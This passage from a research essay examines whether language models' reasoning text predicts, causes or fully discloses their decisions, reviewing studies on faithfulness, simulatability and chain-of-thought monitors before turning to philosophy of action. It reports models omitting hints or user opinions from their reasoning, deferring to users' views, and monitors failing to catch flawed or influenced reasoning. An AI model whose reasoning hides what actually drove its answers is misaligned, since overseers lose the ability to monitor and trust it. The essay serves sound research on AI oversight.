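The researchers then trained both models on the investigator's findings, which taught them to name causes and cite the experiments supporting them. The new explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the trained models wrote confident and specific claims that were often wrong. For example, in a separate test with planted opinions, the trained Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, but also in 82% of the cases where it had not.

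These explanations weren't reasoning text either, since the models ran with reasoning switched off. In an appendix, Karvonen and colleagues describe some cases with reasoning switched on. In one, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list and which it described in its reasoning as a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies. An observer who believed the reasoning would have expected the show's fame to matter wherever it was on the list.

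Another user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 replies, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead, and in 27 of the 30 its reasoning gave no sign of how it would portray him. Replacing his name with an invented one reduced the peace-seeking portrayals to 3 of 30.

These are selected cases, and reasoning text may still help on average. An observer scored an AUC of 0.87 on transcripts with reasoning and 0.81 on transcripts without it. But the two sets of transcripts involved different behaviors, so the gap could have another cause. A direct test would have the observer judge the same claims with the reasoning removed.

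### Training a model to write predictive text

Training might make reasoning text a better guide to a model's behavior. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when its reasoning text lets an observer correctly predict its answer to an altered input. If none of its texts does so, the model rewrites one until the observer predicts correctly, up to ten times. The model then trains on the successful texts and learns to avoid the unsuccessful ones.

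The researchers tested this in two settings. In the first, the original prompt contained a hint, and the altered input was the same question without the hint. In the second, a language model wrote related questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The researchers kept only questions on which the model under study and the observer gave different answers, so that the observer could not succeed just by predicting its own answer.

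The headline results for gpt-oss-120b are a gain of 35 points with hints and 2 points with general questions. The gap is real, but the two figures are on different scales. For general questions, Hase and Potts report the observer's accuracy. For hints, they report the G-mean,

G-mean = √(share of influences detected × share of non-influences correctly passed over).

An observer who never reports an influence scores zero on this measure, even if influences are so rare that the observer is nearly always right. Scores therefore have more room to improve when a model starts out concealing or omitting most hints. On one dataset, training raised the share of influences detected from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%.

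Even the 2-point gain on general questions came only partly from the text. On two of the four datasets, the advantage of having the text grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3 points. On the other two, the observer improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the text. Training in one setting also did not carry over to the other.

In one prompt, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b concluded that eating it was probably not immoral. After training, it wrote that it would normally answer yes but would adjust its response to match the user's view, and then it answered no. An observer could predict from this text that the model would answer yes without the user's opinion, but could predict little about how it would answer if she had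 eaten all the donuts.

### Why the results differ

Mayne and colleagues measured an NSG of 29% for Qwen3-8B, while Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift for the same model, so the choice of model cannot be the main reason for their disagreement. The model could reason before answering only in Mayne's study, which may have made some difference. The strength of the observers cannot explain the disagreement either, because the untrained explanations in Karvonen's study did not help even the weaker observers.

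Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks are responsible, which seems right. A patient record has perhaps eight or ten features, and the altered record differs in only one or two, so an explanation that mentions the four most important features will often include one that changed. In a real conversation, the cause of an error might be a parameter's name, the order of a list or a phrase in the instructions, and the model would have to identify it among hundreds of details.

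The choice of cases also matters. Mayne and colleagues sampled ordinary decisions, whereas Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising ones. The obvious explanation is probably correct when a doctor diagnoses heart disease from chest pain, but it often can't account for a model misreading a simple function. The two results are compatible if models describe their usual criteria fairly well but seldom explain accurately why they departed from them.

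Hase and Potts's results fit this account. A hint is a single, conspicuous feature of the prompt, and a model can learn to mention it whenever it affects the answer. But a general question can differ from the original in many ways, so no one sentence will let the observer predict the effect of every difference.

### What the score depends on

NSG measures how much an explanation improves particular observers' predictions of a model's behavior on a particular set of altered inputs. The score can change with the observers, the inputs, or how well the observers predicted before seeing the explanation.

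Explanations usually help stronger observers less. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, they raised the accuracy of the three weaker observers by 11 or 12 percentage points and that of the two stronger ones by about 5. Normalizing narrows this difference but doesn't remove it, as NSG works out to about 0.33 to 0.36 for the weaker observers and 0.23 or 0.24 for the stronger ones. The 18 models ranked fairly similarly across observers, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, however, the choice of observer determined whether the trained explanations appeared helpful or harmful.

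Part of the gain also came from correcting the observers' tendency to assume that an altered feature must matter. Without an explanation, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model kept its answer. The explanation reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Always predicting the model's first answer would avoid this mistake entirely, so the accuracy of that strategy would be a useful second baseline.

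The altered inputs need to be close enough to the original for the explanation to apply. Mayne and colleagues found that NSG fell steadily as they let more features differ. They also describe a case from Chen and colleagues in which a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer would also need to know what weight the model assigns to the bill, so a wrong prediction would not show that the explanation was false.

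Which features the researchers alter is just as important. Suppose the loan officer tests the agent on 100 altered forms, 90 with a different income and 10 with a different postcode, and gets these invented results:

| Altered feature | Forms | Correct without the text | Correct with the text | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90 | 60 | 80 | 0.67 |
| Postcode | 10 | 5 | 2 | −0.60 |
| Both together | 100 | 65 | 82 | 0.49 |

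The text mentions only income, and it gets an excellent overall score even though it misleads her about the postcode. If she had altered only incomes, she would have seen no sign of a problem. An average over typical inputs suits an officer who wants to predict ordinary decisions, but the regulator should look at the postcode row.

Finally, the score depends on what the observer knows without the explanation. In the main experiment of Mayne and colleagues, observers without the explanation still saw the first question and the model's answer to it. In an appendix, the researchers withheld both. The smallest Qwen model, which had the lowest NSG in the main experiment, then showed the largest gain in its family. It gave the same answer to almost everything, so seeing one of its answers helped observers predict the others. In the new score, the explanation was therefore credited with information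 that the answer alone would have supplied.

### Prediction and monitorability

Reasoning text can be monitorable but give little help in predicting other decisions. If the loan agent writes "the postcode counted against this applicant", a monitor that checks for the use of postcodes will flag the decision. But the officer still doesn't know how much the postcode counted, or whether an income of £45,000 would have outweighed it.

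Hase and Potts gave their models only two options per question, so a monitor that correctly detects a hint's influence can also predict what the model would have answered without the hint. If the model chose the hinted option because of the hint, it would otherwise have chosen the other one. With four options, the monitor could detect the influence without knowing which of the remaining three the model would have chosen.

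The large gain with hints is therefore good evidence of better monitorability but weak evidence of better prediction in general. Hase and Potts measure the two separately, using the G-mean for hints and accuracy for general questions, though they describe both as improvements in faithfulness.

### What system cards report

Developers release many new models with a system card, which describes the tests they ran. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness", so it had no faithfulness score for that model under any definition. Mayne and colleagues also cite the card as evidence that planted cues now rarely sway models. This suggests that the evaluation Anthropic no longer found viable was some form of hint test, which measures disclosure.

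Karvonen and colleagues report that, for the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for things the model had not put into words, such as an awareness that it was being tested or thoughts about how a grader would score it. These checks also concern disclosure, because they look for possible influences that are missing from the text. There was no independent way to confirm what the tools found, and Karvonen and colleagues say this is why the cards mostly hedge their conclusions.

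In these examples, "faithfulness" and the checks closest to it concern what the reasoning text leaves out. They do not measure how well someone could predict the model's next decision from the text. A bank that wanted to know whether its loan officers could rely on the agent's reasoning would have to test for itself how well those officers predict the agent's decisions from it, using the kinds of application they receive.

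## How each property can hold without the others

Reasoning text might help the loan officer predict the agent's decisions without affecting them, or it might determine the decisions but still mislead her. This is hard to demonstrate with real models because nobody knows exactly how they decide, so this section uses four imagined versions of the loan agent whose decision rules are known.

Suppose every applicant earns either £45,000 or £30,000 and lives in either a wealthy area or a poor one. The higher income and the wealthy area count as favorable. Half the applicants have the higher income, half live in a wealthy area, and income and area are independent, so the four combinations are equally common.

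### Four versions of the loan agent

When the applicant's postcode is in a wealthy area, the *postcode agent* writes that the income is sufficient, and when it is in a poor area, the agent writes that the income is insufficient. The agent then does what its text recommends, but the text never mentions the postcode.

The *rule agent* computes its decision directly from the form and approves only applicants who have both favorable factors. It always writes the same text, which correctly states that approval requires both factors. The text has no effect on the decision.

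The *flag agent* writes whether the income is sufficient, judging by income alone, and then follows what it wrote, except that it refuses every file with a fraud flag. It never mentions the flag, which appears on 2% of files, regardless of income or postcode.

The *vague agent* writes that income and postcode both affected its decision, states whether, on balance, it will approve or refuse, and then acts accordingly. It never explains how the two factors combine.

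The loan officer has seen one decision, the approval of an applicant with both favorable factors, and must predict decisions on new forms. Without the agent's text, she expects approval when both factors are favorable and refusal when neither is, and she guesses at random when only one is. She is right about 75% of the time. With the text, she applies whatever rule she infers from it.

| Agent | Does an opposite text flip the decision? | Does the text name every influence? | I(P; A \| C) | Officer right without text | Officer right with text |
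|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Always | No, it omits the postcode | 0 bits | 75% | 50% |
| Rule | Never | Yes | 0.81 bits | 75% | 100% |
| Flag | On 98% of files | No, it omits the flag | 0.07 bits | 74.5% | 99% |
| Vague | Always | Yes | 0 bits | 75% | 75% |

The postcode agent's text fully determines its decisions, but it leaves the officer worse off than having no text. She reads that £45,000 is sufficient and expects the agent to approve higher incomes and refuse lower ones. She is wrong in the half of cases where income and postcode favour different decisions. If she compared many texts, she would eventually notice the agent calling £30,000 sufficient for one applicant and £45,000 insufficient for another. Similarly, in the loan study described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same debt-to-income ratio in two incompatible ways. The hinted texts that Zaman and Srivastava studied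 also partly resemble the postcode agent's, because some of the hint's effect passed through text that never mentioned the hint.

With the flag agent, the officer is wrong about only 1% of applicants, because few applicants have a flag and half of those would have been refused for their income anyway. Among 10,000 applicants, she is wrong about all of the 100 or so who have both the higher income and a flag. A text can omit an influence and still predict well if that influence seldom changes a decision, but the omission still matters to those 100 applicants and to a regulator who wants to know about the flag.

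With small changes, the text of each of these agents would have only one of the three properties. If the flag agent computed its decisions directly from the file, its text would still predict them well, but it would be neither causally relevant nor complete. If the vague agent also computed its decisions directly from the file, its text would name both factors without affecting the decision or improving the officer's predictions. If the postcode agent also refused files with a fraud flag, its text would be causally relevant to most decisions, but it would be incomplete in both senses and would still mislead the officer.

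### A complete text that does not help prediction

Barez and colleagues claim that if a model's reasoning is complete, one can rely on it to predict the model's behavior. The vague agent is a counterexample. Its text is complete in both senses because it names both influences and screens off the form from the decision by stating the decision.

Yet the officer learns nothing from the text about new applicants. Her one approval fits a rule that requires both favorable factors and a rule that accepts either. The two rules give different results for applicants with exactly one favorable factor, who make up half of all applicants. The text does rule out the other two rules, under which only income or only the postcode matters. But if she initially thought all four rules equally likely, she would give an applicant with one favorable factor a 50% chance of approval both before and after reading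 the text.

Screening off doesn't help because it relates a decision only to the text written for that decision. The officer has only the old text until the agent writes about the next applicant, and by then she can read the verdict.

Barez and colleagues could reply that the way the factors combine is itself a critical cause, so the vague text is incomplete. But then a hint test cannot establish completeness, because it checks only whether a text names a factor. The requirement also becomes much more demanding, since ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 kinds of applicants, and a text about one kind would have to imply the right decision for all the others. On this reading, complete reasoning allows prediction by definition.

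Their wider definition of faithfulness is a better defense because it requires an explanation to get the relations between causes right, which the vague text doesn't do. The claim about prediction is more plausible for reasoning that meets this whole definition than for reasoning that is only complete.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* contains a real case that resembles the vague agent. Olmo3-7B, a reasoning model, predicted that a woman with a prediabetic glucose level and low genetic risk did not have diabetes. When her genetic risk was raised to medium, it predicted that she did. Its original reasoning mentioned that low genetic risk could protect her but concluded that glucose was the main determinant. Three observer models read this reasoning and wrongly predicted that the answer would stay the same, although all three had predicted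 the change without it. The reasoning included the factor that mattered but did not indicate that a moderate increase in it would reverse the answer.

### Prediction without influence

Reasoning text can let an observer predict a model's decisions even if the model doesn't use the text to make them. The rule agent's text and decisions both reflect the same rule, so the officer can use the text to predict every decision correctly. But the agent would make the same decisions if the engineer replaced the text with a recipe.

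Explanations written after the answer cannot have influenced it, but in the general-knowledge tests described earlier they improved observers' predictions about as much as reasoning written before the answer.

The difference matters when somebody tries to change the agent. Suppose the bank decides to approve anyone with sufficient income, and the engineer makes the agent's text state the new rule. The officer will expect the agent to approve higher-income applicants from poor areas, but it will keep refusing them. Retraining could instead change the decisions and leave the text the same.

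Something similar happened to Olmo3-7B on the diabetes task. The original model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its text gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training to shorten its reasoning, the model answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. The text still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but it was much less useful for predicting the answers, with its normalized simulatability gain (NSG) falling from 76.7% to 11.8%.

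The rule agent also separates the two meanings of completeness. Its text discloses both influences, but because the text is always the same, it carries no information about any particular decision. The agent approves a quarter of applicants, so someone who has only the text faces an uncertainty of

−(¼ × log₂ ¼ + ¾ × log₂ ¾) ≈ 0.81 bits.

The form removes all of it, which makes I(P; A | C) 0.81 bits.

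### Requirements based on information flow

Jia and colleagues require three things of faithful reasoning text. Sufficiency means that the text leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low. Completeness, in their sense, means screening off. Necessity means that changing the text changes the answer.

The postcode agent fully meets all three requirements. Its text determines the decision, the form adds no information about the decision once the text is known, and replacing the text with an opposite one flips the decision. Yet the text hides the postcode's influence and lowers the officer's accuracy from 75% to 50%. The rule agent fails all three requirements, although its text is true, names both influences and predicts every decision.

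Jia and colleagues mainly look for shortcuts that go straight from the prompt to the answer, and their requirements suit that purpose. But they describe a hint that changes the answer without appearing in the text as a typical failure of completeness. Such a hint violates completeness only if some of its effect bypasses the text, and none of the postcode's effect does in this example.

They also call the three properties logically independent, which is not quite right. The conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) equals H(A | C) minus H(A | P, C), which can't be negative, so it can't exceed H(A | C). A text that leaves almost no uncertainty about the answer must therefore almost screen off the prompt. The reverse does not hold. An agent that decided every application by tossing a coin would meet their completeness requirement with any text, because neither the form nor the text would help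 predict the decision.

### Vulnerable code and expert opinions

These imagined agents refute claims that one property guarantees another, but they can't show how often the properties come apart in practice. Li and colleagues looked for such cases in three open-weight reasoning models. They distinguish four properties:

- reasoning visibility, which means that an observer has access to some form of the reasoning;
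- mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the network encodes the content of a reasoning step and that this encoding helps to cause the output;
- mechanistic localizability, which means that researchers can find a small part of the network where an intervention changes the behavior predictably;
- behavioral monitorability, which means that a given monitor detects the target property on new cases more accurately than a simple baseline.

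None of these is the same as causal relevance, as defined here, or explanatory faithfulness. They argue that evidence for either mechanistic faithfulness or monitorability does not establish the other.

Their first case study is meant to show a monitor failing despite evidence of faithfulness. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 200 pieces of code and asked whether each contained a security vulnerability, what type it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. They then trained probes on the model's activations to detect whether its text contained three reasoning steps, such as tracing how data moves through the program. The probes' average AUCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.98.

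These scores are weak evidence of faithfulness. Li and colleagues recorded the activations while the model reread its own text, and a classifier given only the words did about as well as the probes. For 170 of the 200 outputs, this text included only what came after the reasoning block, so most of the probes' input came from the model's explanation to the user.

An intervention provides better evidence. On 59 cases, the researchers removed the activation pattern associated with identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of the 36 cases where they could read a verdict both with and without the removal, compared with 5 to 11 changes when they removed random patterns (p = 0.051). The identification step disappeared from 13 of the 27 texts that had contained it (p = 0.034). They did not correct these p-values for multiple comparisons. They describe the results as causal evidence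 relevant to faithfulness, not a full validation, and acknowledge that the tests do not establish selective control of the identification step.

A jury of three OpenAI models acted as the monitor. It received the code, the reasoning text, the final answer and a reference answer, and labeled each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 new cases, it matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas always choosing "correct" would have matched 53%. It also did worse than always choosing "correct" for two larger models, with 54 and 58 cases. Across all three sets of cases, it identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

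In one case, the DeepSeek model wrote that null characters embedded in a string would make a program reserve too little memory. All three jurors accepted this claim, but two human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the string and those that copy it all stop at the same null character.

The jury's poor score needs qualification. Li and colleagues deliberately oversampled cases that the monitor got wrong. When they merged the two lower labels, the jury scored 66% against a baseline of 53%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On this easier task, an exploratory jury with models from three companies did significantly better than the baseline for two of the models, but one juror returned usable votes on only a minority of cases. A second expert given the same inputs as the original jury agreed moderately with the human labels, so the inputs seem to have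 contained useful information that the jury missed.

In the second case study, unlike the first, the monitor succeeds. Li and colleagues took 398 multiple-choice questions and prepared four versions of each, or 1,592 prompts in total. One version included a statement that a professor endorsed a particular wrong answer. With that version, the DeepSeek model chose the endorsed answer 112 times, including 48 times on questions it had answered correctly without the endorsement.

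GPT-5.4 then correctly classified all 22 cases, 11 changed and 11 unchanged. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 84.6% to 100%, and the researchers had selected the cases using results from their experiments on the network. A rule based only on the final answer also classified all 22 correctly, because every changed answer was the professor's wrong one and every unchanged answer was correct. GPT-5.4 also had the answer key. Its success therefore does not show that the reasoning text helped, and an auditor without the key could not count on the same result.

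To find where in the network the endorsement had its effect, Li and colleagues copied activations from a run without the endorsement into a run with it. They measured how far this restored the model's original preference:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted),

where m is the margin by which the network favors the correct answer over the endorsed one. If m is 3 without the endorsement, −1 with it and 1 after the copying, R is 2/4, or 0.5. They ran seven tests of this kind. A scan over many positions and layers found places where copying appeared to restore more of the preference in changed cases than in unchanged ones, but the difference did not hold up when they tested those places further.

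About 73% of the texts mentioned the professor, but the researchers could not show that these mentions matched how the endorsement worked inside the network. They add that their failure to find a compact mechanism doesn't prove that none exists or that the texts are unfaithful.

Neither study is as clear a counterexample as the four agents. In the first, the evidence for faithfulness is incomplete. In the second, nobody tested whether the reasoning text affected the answer, and the monitor may not have needed the text. Li and colleagues say they have not proved the properties fully independent. Their studies better support the narrower point that neither the probe scores alone nor the monitor's 22 correct answers alone are a good basis for claiming the other property.

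They propose that researchers report each link in such an argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their hypothetical example, a university audits a tutoring assistant. They would let the university use the monitor to flag swayed answers on similar cases, but not show students the reasoning text as an account of how the model reached its answer. Trusting that the answer was based on the text would depend on an assumption that the university could test by editing the text.

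### Prediction and monitoring after the same training

*Efficient Reasoning Training* provides stronger evidence that prediction and monitorability can change separately, because it measures the two before and after the same training. The study trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B to write shorter reasoning. One of the training methods, L1, rewards a model for matching a length stated in the prompt.

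They measured prediction with NSG on the seven datasets that Mayne and colleagues used. To measure monitorability, they added a cue to the prompt, such as the user's political views or a claim that most doctors chose a certain wrong diagnosis. A monitor that saw only the reasoning text had to detect whether the cue had influenced the answer.

Their monitoring score accounts for answers that would have matched the cue without it. Suppose a cue raises the share of matching answers from 20% to 80%. At least 60/80, or 75%, of the matching answers are then due to the cue. If the monitor flags 60% of all matching answers, its detection score is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. The overall score multiplies this by a penalty for false alarms, so if the monitor correctly leaves 90% of the other cases unflagged, both with and without the cue, the result is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

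The two measures moved apart in both directions:

| Model after L1 training | Change in NSG | Change in monitoring score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | From 38.4% to about 21% | Fell by no more than 0.08 for users' views |
| Qwen3-8B, shortest setting | From 29.8% to 30.6% | Fell by more than 0.2 for medical cues |

Olmo3-7B's text was about 70% shorter after training, but it still showed the influence of the user's views. Qwen3-8B's text was as useful for prediction as before, but it acknowledged the medical cue less often. The monitor judged that the text ignored the cue in 40% of the answers that matched it, up from 6%.

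The researchers measured prediction and monitorability on different tasks, so this does not show that any single text had one property without the other. Training also made Olmo3-7B more likely to give different answers to the same question, which limits how well anyone could predict it. This change accounts for 70% to 77% of the model's loss in NSG under L1, so its lower NSG doesn't mean that its text described its decisions less accurately. Across all 15 combinations of model and training setting, changes in NSG correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in text length (0.46).

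### Separate scores for separate failures

Even tests of a single property can give conflicting results. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to do better on one test of faithfulness and then checked their results on the others. For each question, they sampled several reasoning texts and trained the model on the highest-scoring one. In some runs, they also trained it to avoid the lowest-scoring one.

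Four of the tests each changed the text in a different way, by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. Training on one of these tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, compared with an expected 36 if improvements and declines had been equally likely. Some conflict between tests is unsurprising, because the answer should change after a mistake but stay the same after a paraphrase. A model that becomes more sensitive to every edit will do better on the mistake test and worse on the paraphrase test.

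Training on a test that makes a model unlearn a reasoning step, like the one Zaman and Srivastava used, had more consistent benefits, improving the other scores in 47 of 55 cases. Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because the results depend on how researchers identify an acknowledgment, so their study cannot show whether making text more influential also makes it disclose more.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports similarly weak agreement. In a small comparison on one model, the paper's measure of faithfulness correlated with earlier measures at about 0.10 to 0.30. The paper attributes this to the measures capturing different things, but noisy measures of the same thing can also correlate weakly.

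An experiment inside small networks suggests how a model's report could fail to match its behavior. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B either reported a color or applied a rule that depended on it. Changing one set of activation patterns always changed the reported color but never the conclusion from the rule. Changing another set did the reverse. The separation was only partial in a second model, Falcon3, where changing the report also changed the conclusion 49% of the time. The experiment did not involve reasoning text, but it shows that a network can hold separate versions of the same fact for reporting and for use.

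Some benchmarks score separate kinds of failure directly. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which human reviewers had approved every step. To test what they call causality, they replaced one step with a version that didn't follow from the steps before it. To test coverage, they deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps. They then asked three language models to find the illogical steps and rate how complete each solution was.

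In this benchmark, "causality" means that a step follows logically, and "coverage" means that the solution includes the necessary steps. Neither score measures whether the steps affected the answer or what else influenced the model. By these standards, the postcode agent's text could be perfectly logical and have no gaps.

The results show that a judge can be good at finding one kind of failure and poor at finding another. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the illogical steps, the most of the three judges, though it also rejected 29.6% of the correct ones. It was the worst at recognizing missing steps. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, it gave the solutions an average of 3.29 out of 4 for completeness, while the other two judges gave about 2.9. The reference score was 2.17, although this came from GPT-4.1 with access to the deleted steps and not from human reviewers.

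A missing step in a proof leaves a gap between the steps around it, but the flag agent's text has no such gap, because "the income is sufficient" reads the same whether or not the file has a fraud flag.

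## What philosophers require of acting for a reason

A person's explanation of her action can also make sense and still be wrong about why she acted. Philosophers of action ask what makes something the reason a person acted on, rather than just a reason she had. Much of the modern debate starts from Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001).

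### Having a reason and acting for it

On Davidson's account, a reason for acting consists of a "pro attitude" toward actions of a certain kind, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim, and a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, a man who flips a switch for light wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. If he also unknowingly alerts a prowler, his reason explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though Davidson counts these as one action described in two ways.

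Suppose a man wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help, but exercises only because a friend will be at the gym. His wish to lose weight gives him a reason to exercise and makes exercising sensible from his point of view, but he does not exercise because of it. Davidson explained this "because" by arguing that the reason someone acts on is a cause of the action.

Davidson argued that, failing a satisfactory alternative, only a causal account promised to explain the connection between a reason and an action. He did not claim to have proved that account. Many philosophers of the time thought they had an alternative, inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, on which a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. In an example of A. I. Melden's, a driver raises his arm, and we understand this when we learn that he was signaling a turn. Davidson replied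 that a driver may be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal and know how, and yet raise his arm for some other reason, such as to wave to a friend. The circumstances are the same in both cases, so they can't explain why he raised his arm.

Davidson's opponents also argued that a cause must be distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to turn on the light is connected in meaning to turning it on. He answered that such connections depend on how we describe events. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true because of its wording, but the fire still had a cause.

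Another objection was that causes require general laws, and no strict law connects wanting to lose weight with exercising. Davidson agreed that there is no such law, but he thought a law could cover the same events by describing them in other terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, the law connecting them need not mention newspaper pages. Similarly, a law that covers the man's wish and his exercise might belong to neurology or physics.

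These replies helped make the causal view dominant again. *Reasons, actions, and the will: The fall and rise of causalism* gives Davidson most of the credit for its return.

### Causes that work in the wrong way

Ten years later, Davidson described a case in which a reason causes the action it supports but the person does not act for that reason. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do this. This want and belief give him a reason to let go, but they unnerve him so much that his grip loosens without his intending it. Philosophers call such a route from reason to movement a deviant causal chain.

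In other cases, the causal chain goes wrong only after the person has acted. In an example Davidson borrows from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally, yet we hesitate to say that he killed intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that a result is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the person had reasoned it would. The man had reasoned that a bullet would kill the victim, so the killing does not meet this condition.

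Armstrong's suggestion doesn't help with the climber, who had no complicated plan for events to depart from. In his case, things go wrong between his wanting and the movement of his hand. Davidson considered requiring the belief and the want to first cause a desire to loosen his hold, which then causes him to loosen it. But each of these steps could also happen in the wrong way, for instance if the new desire unnerved him. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action, and in 1978 he settled for saying that they must cause it "in the right way", an account he called incomplete and unsatisfactory.

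According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Alvin Goldman proposed leaving scientists to discover what counts as causing an action in the right way, but most later defenders of the causal view accepted that philosophers had to explain it. One influential idea, which Christopher Peacocke developed in 1979, is that the movement must be sensitive to the content of the reason or intention behind it. If the climber had decided to let go with only his left hand, or to wait until his partner was above a ledge, an intentional movement would have changed accordingly, but a nervous tremor would have been much the same.

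Peacocke saw a difficulty with this in the case of a patient whose brain has lost its connection to his arm. A neurophysiologist reads from the patient's brain exactly which movement he intends and stimulates his muscles to produce it. The movement matches the intention in every detail, but it depends on the neurophysiologist's decision to cooperate, so it is doubtful whether the patient has moved his own arm. Peacocke ruled out chains that pass through another person's intentions. This is plausible, since an implant that did the same job would seem to be just a replacement nerve, but it adds a second requirement that sensitivity does not explain.

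John Bishop's *Natural Agency* (1989) also considers feedback. In a normal action, the person registers how the movement is going and corrects it if it strays from what she intended. The climber's plan does not guide the loosening of his hand in this way. Some philosophers think that what happens during a movement matters more than how it began.

### The driver who does not intervene

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt objected that causal theories locate the difference between actions and mere happenings in earlier events. He thought the difference lay in the person's relation to the movement while it is going on. A movement is purposive, in the words Carter quotes, when its course "is subject to adjustments which compensate for the effects of forces" that would otherwise interfere with it. Frankfurt counted a movement as an action only if the person guides it. The widening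 of a person's pupils when the light fades is purposive, but it isn't an action because the person doesn't guide it.

A person can guide a movement without intervening in it. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is content with its speed and direction, so he never steers or brakes. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene if necessary.

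Suppose the driver had fallen asleep and the car had happened to follow exactly the same path. A film of the road would show no difference between the two journeys unless something went wrong, such as a child running into the road. Guidance therefore depends partly on what would happen in circumstances that may never arise.

Causal theorists such as Alfred Mele reply that the driver's readiness must consist in something, such as noticing how fast the car is going, wanting to reach the bottom safely, and intending to brake if the car goes too fast. These states explain why he sits still, so they may be causes after all. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) instead takes cases like the climber's as a reason to give up causal theories and build an account of action on control.

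Guidance also leaves Davidson's "because" unexplained. The driver may be coasting to save fuel or because he enjoys the quiet, and he would guide the car the same way in either case. To find out which reason he is acting on, we might ask whether he would start the engine if fuel were free. *Die Natur der menschlichen Handlung in Bezug auf Frankfurts Handlungstheorie*, an article on Frankfurt's theory, similarly concludes that guidance is not enough. On its account, reasons start an action, an aim directs it, and guidance carries it out.

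This division of labor is sensible because guidance and acting for a reason can each occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* cites Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across a table. The spider directly controls its legs, and their movements serve a purpose, but we need not suppose that it has weighed any reasons. Conversely, a person may throw a ball for an excellent reason and have no control over it once it leaves her hand.

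### A sound and what it means

A reason for acting has a content, such as that exercise will help one lose weight. Even if a belief with this content causes a person to exercise, we can still ask whether the content made any difference. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), illustrates the question with a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the meaning does not contribute to the shattering, because the glass would have shattered even if the words had meant something else or nothing at all.

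Now suppose she sings, in Italian, that the theater is on fire, and the Italian speakers in the audience leave. If she sang the same warning in German, the German speakers would leave, even though the sound was different. If the Italian words had meant that dinner was ready, the same sound would have had a different effect. The audience learns the meaning only through the sound, but they leave because of what the sound means. We can distinguish the effects of sound from the effects of meaning by varying each separately.

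Dretske feared that beliefs might be like the words a soprano sings, whose meaning plays no part when her voice shatters a glass. If a belief is a brain state, its electrical and chemical properties seem enough to move the muscles, and what the person believes may have no influence. His solution distinguishes what triggers a movement now from what established the connection between the trigger and the movement. A child who has burned her fingers learns to pull her hand away from a glowing stove. A state of her brain came to control her hand because it indicated heat. On Dretske's view, what that state indicates therefore helps explain why it now moves her hand.

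A common objection is that an exact physical duplicate of the child, created a moment ago, would also pull its hand away, although it has never learned anything. What the state indicates therefore seems to explain how the child acquired the connection, not what happens in her brain when she sees the stove. Dretske can answer that these are different questions, and that someone who asks why this state moves her hand is asking partly about her history. But the objection shows that his account makes content relevant through what the child learned in the past.

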